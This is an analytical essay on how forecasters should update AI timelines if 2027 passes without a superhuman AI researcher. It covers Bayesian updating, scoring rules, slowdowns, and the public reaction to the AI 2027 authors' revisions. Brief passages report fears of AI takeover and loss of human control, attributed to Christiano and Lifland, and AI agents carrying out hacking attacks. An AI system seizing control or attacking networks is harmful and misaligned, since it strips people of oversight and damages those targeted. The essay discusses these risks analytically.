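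These August forecasts are out of date, but the newer ones raise a similar issue. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. One kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's progress, and had a median of February 2027. Another extended the trend in employees' own estimates of their uplift from AI, and gave mid-2028. If 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, that would be a clear failure for the first method but would barely affect the second. The forecasters could therefore respond to a miss by trusting some methods less, as well as by changing the date.

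By the end of 2027 forecasters will also have another year of measurements, so they should not simply rescale an old distribution. They can plan in advance how to respond to new evidence, as Greenblatt did in late 2025. He wrote that he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks of several weeks. That change would multiply his odds by about 2.8. Few forecasters give such numbers in advance, though doing so lets others check whether they later change their minds as much as they said they would.

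Greenblatt also said that if 2026 went roughly as he expected, he would lower his chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 but become more confident that current methods would lead to powerful AI within 15 years. So the same year of evidence could lower a forecaster's probability of powerful AI by an early date and raise the probability for a later one, and reporting only a median could hide both changes.

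Measurements can also change a forecast more than a missed date would. Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, and METR then estimated a factor of about 2 at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given the AI-driven part of that speed-up less than a 4% chance. If a rival model had given it 20%, the result would favor the rival by at least 5 to 1. But that ratio only applies if METR measured the speed-up correctly, which is harder to establish than whether a date has passed.

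Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". A consistent forecaster has to be willing to update in either direction. Someone who moved a date from 2030 to 2027 because METR found acceleration should have been ready to move it later if METR had found none.

### Searching the drawers

The psychologists Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold studied how people's expectations should change during a search that keeps failing. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994), they describe someone looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in the desk, and if it is, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time.

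The easiest way to solve the problem is to imagine ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them desk drawers and two elsewhere. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six places remain, four of them drawers, so the letter has a 4/6 chance of being in the desk and a 1/6 chance of being in the next drawer.

| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
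|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Suppose a desk has *n* drawers and the starting chance that the letter is in the desk is *L*. After *i* empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is *L*(*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *iL*), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is *L*/(*n* − *iL*). With each empty drawer, the searcher should become less hopeful about the desk and more hopeful about the next drawer. Falk and her colleagues call these two changing probabilities hope functions.

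Most of the 61 students the researchers tested got this wrong. Each student answered one question about the long-run chance and one about the next step, based on either the desk or a similar story about waiting for a late bus. Only 12 got the direction of both changes right, and none gave a correct set of numbers. Many kept one of the two chances fixed. Some said the letter still had an 80% chance of being in the desk however many drawers were empty, and others said each remaining drawer still had a 10% chance.

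Both mistakes have equivalents in arguments about AI. If 2027 passes without AGI, a believer who is still just as sure that it will arrive by 2030 has kept the chance for the whole desk fixed. A doubter who says that AGI in 2028 can't be more likely than it seemed at the start of 2027 makes the other mistake, which is to keep the chance for the next drawer fixed.

Unlike drawers, years have no fixed number, and forecasters rarely consider them equally likely. A miss always raises the probability of each remaining year above what the forecaster originally gave it, because the failed year's probability is spread over the years that remain. But the next year's chance can be lower than the chance she gave the year that failed. In the 60/20/20 example above, she gave 2027 a 60% chance. After the miss, she gives the next three years 50% between them, which is only about 21% a year if she spreads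 the risk evenly.

A forecast with a steady yearly chance falls in between. The distribution used earlier to explain the median had 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028, 12% for 2029 and 10% for 2030. After each miss, the chance for the following year is about 19%, because 15/80, 12/65 and 10/53 are all close to 0.19. The forecaster's median starts in 2030 and moves to 2031 if nothing happens in 2027. It stays a little over three years away as long as nothing happens and her yearly chance doesn't change.

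The original forecast implies this change, even though it can look like an excuse. A better sign of an excuse is a median that moves less than the original distribution implies, with no new evidence to explain the difference. The 60/20/20 forecaster should move her median to the end of 2030. If she moves it to 2028 instead, she needs to say what she learned during 2027 that raised her probability for 2028.

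A forecaster who gives the milestone a steady 19% chance each year can keep postponing the expected date, but each year without the milestone should reduce trust in the forecast. Suppose a rival forecast gives the milestone a 2% chance each year. A year without it is 0.98/0.81, or about 1.2, times as likely under the rival forecast as under the 19% forecast. Five such years in a row are 2.6 times as likely, and ten are 6.7 times as likely. A reader who began by trusting the two forecasts equally should give the 19% forecast about a 28% chance of being right after five such years and 13% after ten.

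### Whether the years before 2030 count for more

A steady yearly chance makes sense only if the causes of progress continue at about the same rate. Many people with short timelines expect those causes to weaken around 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that better AI requires exponential growth in investment and the number of researchers, and that at current rates this growth will start to hit limits around 2030. It concludes that we will probably either have AGI by about then or see progress slow significantly. Benjamin Todd made the same argument in 2025 in *The case for AGI by 2030*. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, with electric power and chip production among the main constraints.

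A company can double its spending every year while the sums are small, but after enough doublings it would need a noticeable share of the whole economy. Its spending can stay enormous after that, but it can't keep doubling. If progress depends on repeated doubling, a breakthrough is most likely in the years before spending reaches that limit.

Anyone who accepts this argument should revise their forecast substantially if years pass without the milestone. For example, suppose the milestone has a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030 and a 4% chance in each year after that.

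| Last year without the milestone | Median date |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Around the start of 2032 |
| 2027 | Around the end of 2035 |
| 2028 | Around the end of 2039 |
| 2029 | Around the end of 2043 |
| 2030 | Around the end of 2047 |

Each missed year moves the median about four years later, because a year before 2030 carries about as much chance of AGI arriving as four years afterwards. Four missed years in a row, from 2027 to 2030, would move the median about 16 years later. A forecaster who argues from the limited window that AGI is probably close, but moves her date by only one year after each miss, is no longer following her own argument.

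One objection comes from 80,000 Hours, itself a source for the argument, which notes that new drivers of progress have come along every couple of years and could sustain or even accelerate it. Todd also allowed for outcomes between clear AGI by 2030 and a clear slowdown. AI itself might be the next driver. If AI does more of the research, companies no longer need to multiply their human staff, and better methods can partly replace bigger training runs.

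METR's report partly supports this objection. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and, as The Indian Express reports, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If so, companies have sped up progress without faster growth in the input people most expect to run short. But this progress could still depend on training compute growing at its usual rate, and a shortage of chips or electricity would slow that growth.

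Tadepalli is less convinced that AI was the main cause, because METR did not rule out faster growth in Anthropic's experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. He expects that experimental compute mattered about as much as AI's help.

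Tadepalli also finds very high estimates of AI's help hard to believe. By his calculation, if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's, but the gap between 1.3 and 7 is still large.

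How to interpret a missed date depends on what caused the acceleration. If much of it came from extra chips for experiments, it depends on an input that can't keep multiplying, so the window for reaching the milestones is short and a 2027 without them uses up part of it. If most of it came from AI's own work, the window could stay open well past 2030, and the chance of reaching the milestones each year might rise.

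The limits may also come later than people thought. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, said in August that he expected more investment in AI than he had in December, and that the project had not updated its data on compute and other inputs since then. The project also reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but for the revenue method in its August forecast it assumed a current rate of five- to sevenfold. Even at that rate, companies could pay for much more computing power out of their own income, although power stations and chip factories take time to build. The evidence from 2026 makes 2030 look more like a rough guess than a firm date for these limits, but it doesn't show that spending, staff and compute can keep growing at their present rates.

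### When a slowdown cancels the test

All of these calculations assume that companies were trying to reach the milestone as fast as they could. The AI Futures Project's forecasts apply only in that case, which the project explained in August it found "more informative to forecast" than how much governments might slow AI down. A miss after a substantial deliberate slowdown would therefore not count for or against its forecast.

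People who doubt short timelines often attach the same condition to their forecasts. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* lists signs that would distinguish a fast path to AGI from a slow one, and its slow path assumes no catastrophe or deliberate pause. If one of these slowed AI progress, the result would not clearly support either side.

This has become a practical problem because AI companies paused some work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI was pausing training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown that year. According to The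 Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

But a pause does not always slow progress much. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, extra experiments on its other models made up for most of the lost computing power. METR estimated that in October, after Anthropic's own pause, the company's progress was still about twice as fast as its old rate. If any pause were enough to void a forecast, the events of 2026 would already have done so, and no forecast about the leading companies could fail.

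Forecasters can avoid this by defining a slowdown beforehand. The definition should rest on decisions by companies and governments, such as how much computing power they allow for training and experiments, and not on how fast AI improves, because slow improvement is what doubters predict. For example, a forecaster could count a slowdown only if a safety decision or a law led the leading company to cut its computing power for AI development by at least half for three months or more, and an outside auditor confirmed the cut. A cut caused by a shortage of money or chips would not count.

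The forecaster should also say how far a slowdown would move the date. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher who expects broadly superhuman AI around the end of 2027, wants companies to slow research to about a quarter of its current pace. If they did that from July 2027, six months of normal progress would take 24 months, and a forecast for the end of 2027 could be tested in July 2029 instead. Real research would not slow so uniformly, but a later deadline is better than never testing the forecast. The AI Futures Project's August model simulates the leading company's training run and can estimate the effect of policies that reduce computing power, so the project could publish how far each policy would move its dates.

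Companies may be more likely to slow down when AI is close to the milestone, which can make a good forecast look overconfident. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology could reach the milestone in 2027. If it could, there is a 50% chance that companies get frightened and slow down before it does, and if it couldn't, there is only a 5% chance that they slow down. The milestone will then arrive in only about 34% of the cases without a slowdown, because most slowdowns happen when AI was about to succeed. A forecaster who gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone if nobody slowed down would be right, but she would look overconfident if we judged her only on the cases where nobody did.

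She can make herself easier to judge by also forecasting whether the milestone will arrive on time, with or without a slowdown. If she gives it a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. That forecast would still count if a slowdown happened, but it would mix her views about technology with her views about politics. Publishing the three numbers behind it would let readers see which part went wrong.

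### Scoring many forecasts

Even a perfectly defined date gives only one result, so we need many questions and a scoring rule to learn whether a forecaster's probabilities are generally reliable. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the milestone doesn't arrive by the date, Ann's 60% forecast scores 0.36 and Ben's 5% forecast scores 0.0025. If it does, Ann scores 0.16 and Ben scores 0.9025.

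Forecasters expect their best Brier score when they state what they really believe. Someone who believes the chance is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 if she says so, but a worse 0.33 if she says 90% to sound impressive. The score also partly addresses the complaint that wide forecasts can never fail. Someone who says 50% to everything will never look badly wrong on any single question, but will average 0.25, which a better-informed forecaster can beat over time.

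The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty more severely, since anyone who gives an event no chance gets an infinitely bad score if it occurs. After a miss, Ann scores log 0.40 and Ben scores log 0.95. The difference between their scores is the logarithm of 0.95/0.40, and that ratio is the likelihood ratio of about 2.4 calculated above. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so adding up log scores over many independent questions combines many small pieces of evidence.

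It can take many questions to show which of two forecasters is better. If Ann says 60% and Ben says 40% on every question, and Ann's probabilities are correct, each question favors her by a factor of only about 1.08 on average. We would need about 37 independent questions to expect a 20 to 1 result in her favor.

AI questions are rarely independent, because fast progress would raise revenue, benchmark scores and uplift together. Twenty questions that all depend on the speed of progress may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. The 15 quantitative predictions that the AI Futures Project graded in February are also limited because the project compared predicted values with actual ones to estimate a pace. That comparison shows how far off the predictions were, but not whether events the forecasters gave a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

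The project could provide that evidence with little extra work. It already gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the automated coder. If it also gave 10%, 50% and 90% values for the next quarter's revenue, capability index and staff survey results, an outsider could check whether about 80% of the results fell between the 10% and 90% values, as they should. Results that kept falling outside that range would show before the end of 2027 that the forecaster was overconfident, whether or not the main milestone had arrived.

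## What happened when the AI 2027 authors moved their dates

Nobody can know yet how people will react if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher. The closest evidence so far is how people responded publicly when the AI 2027 authors moved their dates later, and again when they moved them earlier.

### The revisions

The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and Lifland, the two authors who have published the most forecasts.

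| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | – | The team starts work on the scenario |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Later 2020s or early 2030s (all the other authors) | The others expect slower automation |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor |
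| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo also lowers the horizon he requires |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | Same update |
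| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Comparing dates from different rows can mislead, because the authors kept changing the milestone. Kokotajlo gave 2030 for strong AGI in November 2025 and late 2029 for an automated coder in December. An automated coder is easier to reach, so the earlier date does not show that he expected faster progress. In August 2026 he expected an automated coder in 2027, but in November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a later step, in the same year. His forecast had therefore become shorter, although the year was unchanged. Lifland's date for the superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years in those three months.

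The big delay of December 2025 came mostly from a new forecasting model and only a little from new measurements of time horizons. Switching the milestone from the superhuman coder to the slightly easier automated coder made the delay look a little smaller than it was.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for moving the dates earlier. It had results for three new models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6), and it had switched to METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They based these cuts partly on the new results and partly on a second look at old ones. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

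The lower requirement reflected a judgment about how good an AI has to be rather than a measurement of AI's abilities. It probably accounted for at most about six months of the total change of roughly a year and a half.

In August the forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed but that better methods made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's report showed a speed-up that was very unlikely under their most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning it into a date. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027. Their full model gave later dates when they assumed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May than when they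 used the November figure alone.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they depend heavily on information about one company. The forecasters said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent. They acknowledged that they might have made modeling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also tried to work out why their August model had failed, but could not settle on an explanation. Even so, they titled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is more definite than the forecasts in it.

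### How people took the later dates

Marcus announced in November 2025 that the scenario had "officially been postponed", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained about the change too. On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the mode to the scenario's website, "to prevent misunderstandings".

The news spread much further in January 2026, after The Guardian reported on the December forecasts. The Irish Examiner ran the story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Antena 3 in Romania published *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), tportal in Croatia published *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse postponed?"), and Dnes.bg in Bulgaria published *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*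 ("The destruction of humanity by AI is postponed"). All four relied on the same Guardian report, so their coverage is not evidence that journalists in four countries independently reached the same view.

The articles were more careful than the headlines. Antena 3, for example, reported that 2027 had only been the most likely date and that some of the authors had later ones. It added that the new forecast put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and gave no date for the end of humanity. But the early 2030s was Lifland's forecast, while Kokotajlo, the expert in the headlines, expected an automated coder in late 2029.

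eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling" from a prediction that autonomous coding would "likely occur by 2027". This confuses the most likely year with a likely one. On 27 January the authors published a correction, which Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes. They said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. On the project's blog the correction got 65 likes, compared with 188 for the December forecast, and it can't have reached many of the people who saw the headlines.

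The authors disclosed their later medians when they published the scenario, and in 2025 one of them told Lunt that the whole team agreed timelines were longer than 2027. Their point about the mode can still sound like a defense that Tetlock found was common among experts whose predictions failed, that they were wrong only about the timing. But the authors moved their medians when they changed their minds, did not blame an outside shock, and in November 2026 wrote that their own model had been wrong. They handled this better than many of Tetlock's experts did, though they have not yet had to explain a date that passed.

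### Whether the dispute cooled

Some people did become less worried. Malcolm Murray, a risk expert who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that many others had also moved to later dates during 2025 because they noticed how uneven AI's performance was. According to Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, decided that AI was in a slump while forecasters, including the AI 2027 authors, were lengthening their timelines. Wiblin changed his mind about two months later, after programmers began to praise Claude Opus 4.5.

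Twyman is a second-hand source, and neither case shows that the AI 2027 revision changed anyone's mind. Murray's colleagues and Wiblin could see the same AI systems as the AI 2027 authors, so they may have changed their views for similar reasons.

Others questioned how much the date mattered, both when it seemed to be receding and when it seemed close again. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, told The Guardian that the term AGI had made sense when AI could only play chess or Go but meant less now that systems were fairly general. In April 2026 an Observer article for business readers argued that the disruption had already started, and that even if AI stopped improving that day, institutions and labor markets would need more than a decade to absorb the systems already in use. In November, when the date seemed close again, Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion that nearly every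 discussion of AI safety in San Francisco was about whether self-improving AI was near and whether to slow down. He increasingly doubted that this was the right discussion.

People still listened to the authors after they moved their dates later. The AI Futures Project released an international plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and proposals for US regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. By then, however, he had moved his dates earlier again, and AI agents had carried out several widely reported hacking attacks. The Senate might have been less interested if his forecast had stayed where it was in January and the attacks had not happened.

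### How people took the earlier dates

The November 2026 forecast caused more alarm and more disagreement. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and the warning reached Swedish readers through Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* ("New AI report sparks fear"). His warning would be hard to judge afterwards because people mean different things by loss of control. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon pointed out, in an exchange that Zvi quotes, that some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. If people still seem to be running their governments in November 2027, Lifland will have been wrong in the first sense, but he could still argue he was right in the second.

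Christiano gave three days of talks about the situation and appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Zvi reports that Christiano said there that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Zvi thought part of the shift toward earlier forecasts was overdue, but that some people had gone too far and were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also complained that people were giving dates for different events, such as when AI takes over research, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when everyone can see that AI is in charge. A forecaster could expect the first in 2027 and the last much later, so two people who both say "2027" may still disagree.

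Mother Jones reported that even within the AI safety community, most people thought the extreme risks were a few years away, not a few months. The skeptics it describes take AI's abilities seriously but doubt there will be a runaway explosion. They point out that recent progress has depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. They could also cite a new OpenAI report, which used a measure similar to METR's and found that the company's models were improving only slightly faster than before. Cotra, who is much more worried, agreed with an unnamed skeptic that the public needed far more concrete evidence.

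Some critics questioned METR's independence because it can study a company only if the company cooperates. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR takes no money from AI companies and has since changed its rules so that such an offer would lead to recusal. The AI 2027 authors relied on METR's report more than on any other source, so if the milestones do not arrive in 2027, METR's reputation will probably suffer as well as theirs.

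Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. Less than three weeks later, by 22 November, he had become less comfortable with that position and thought people were "updating too quickly".

The dispute is sharper now than in 2025, when Lunt and the AI 2027 authors all expected timelines to extend past 2027. By late 2026 the authors were saying that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive within about a year, which their critics thought unlikely.

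### Why a missed date is stronger evidence

All these people were responding to changes in a forecast, which are weaker evidence than a missed date would be, because forecasters can move a date when nothing in the world has changed. In December 2025 the AI 2027 authors moved their dates mostly because they had changed their model, so anyone who took the new dates as news that AI had slowed down was largely mistaken. Forecasters can also revise a date more than once. Someone who dismissed the scenario in January 2026 because its authors had moved their dates would have had to reconsider by November, because they had moved them again.

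The AI Futures Project's history of AI forecasts includes an example of the difference between a revised forecast and a failed one. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Until 2010 passed without AGI, someone could still have argued that his original date was right and the revision was the mistake.

A missed date would probably also get more attention than a revised one. Few people follow a blog closely enough to notice a median moving from 2028 to 2029, but the scenario has 2027 in its name, so anyone who has heard of it can tell when the date has passed. The 2025 revisions brought the authors some embarrassing headlines and a complaint from a White House adviser, and a miss could do them more damage.

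### What a quiet 2027 could do to credibility

Lunt has already imagined some gloating at Christmas 2027 if the forecast misses. The more serious fear is that a miss would make people ignore later warnings, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. The boy was lying, but honest forecasters can have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a disaster a 20% chance each year. There is still about a one-in-three chance that five years pass without one. By then many listeners will have stopped paying attention, even though the risk in the sixth year is still 20%.

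Zvi predicts in *AI #194* that if the world has not changed radically by the end of 2027, some people will call forecasters "discredited" and use this to dismiss concerns about AI safety for good. He thinks some are preparing the argument now, partly to scare others out of giving warnings. He calls this illogical and usually in bad faith. Some of them may well be insincere, but someone who has heard about 2027 for three years and then sees nothing happen could lose trust in good faith.

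Zvi accepts that forecasters should lose some credibility, and compares them to Nate Silver in 2016. Silver's final forecast gave Hillary Clinton about a 71% chance of winning the US presidential election, leaving Donald Trump a real chance, while others were 99% sure of Clinton. If she had won, the result would have favored the 99% forecasts over Silver's by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.99/0.71).

The comparison fits someone who gives a milestone about a 30% chance of arriving in 2027. It is too generous to Lifland and Kokotajlo, who now call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely. If it doesn't arrive that year, they would be more like a forecaster who made Trump the favorite and then saw him lose. If by "likely" they mean 60%, they give a miss a 40% chance, so a miss could count against them by up to 2.5 to 1.

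People also tend to remember a forecaster's boldest date. Zvi points out that even if a forecaster's probabilities are good, most events will happen later than the earliest median they ever gave. Kokotajlo has given at least five medians since 2024, for several milestones, and anyone who judges him only by the first will probably find him too early. This is a good reason to score all of his forecasts, but "2027 was only one of several dates" will sound like an excuse to people who never saw the others.

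Todd found that the forecasters who expected slower progress have a worse recent record. He thinks people would have done well to assume that whatever AI company leaders promised within six months would take 6 to 18 months. His own 2025 article on AGI by 2030 turned out too cautious, though many readers had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that this kind of record will be a worse guide from now on. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast mostly came true, while most of those about politics and culture did not, and Nardo expects politics, the economy and culture to matter more in the future. If so, readers should judge the parts of a forecast separately. A year without a superhuman AI researcher would count against the authors where their record is strongest, while a wrong prediction about how governments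 respond to one would be less surprising.

### Precautions and plans

A missed forecast could also weaken support for precautions, because some of the authors' advice depends on the date. Lifland and colleagues wrote that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. Politicians who acted on that advice would struggle to defend their decision in 2028 if no such AI had come close to existing.

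One answer is that many precautions are worth taking whichever year AI arrives. The authors published their international plan and their proposals for US regulation when Lifland still expected a superhuman AI researcher around 2030. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance of dangerously capable AI by the end of 2031, including a 10% chance in 2027. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is 40/90, or 44%. A system of outside audits that takes two years to set up would still be nearly as valuable as before.

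The case for an emergency pause in 2027, unlike the case for audits, depends on the 2027 forecast. If companies stopped development for six months in early 2027 and dangerous AI turned out to be ten years away, they would have given up six months of progress for little extra safety, and might refuse to stop a second time. But as Mother Jones notes, if people with short timelines are right, there isn't much time to wait for better evidence.

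Zvi thinks people should make plans that could work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he wants more time. He also tells readers to be ready for the world to look mostly normal in 2029. An AI safety charity that followed his advice might spend more than usual in 2027 while keeping enough money to pay its staff until 2030.
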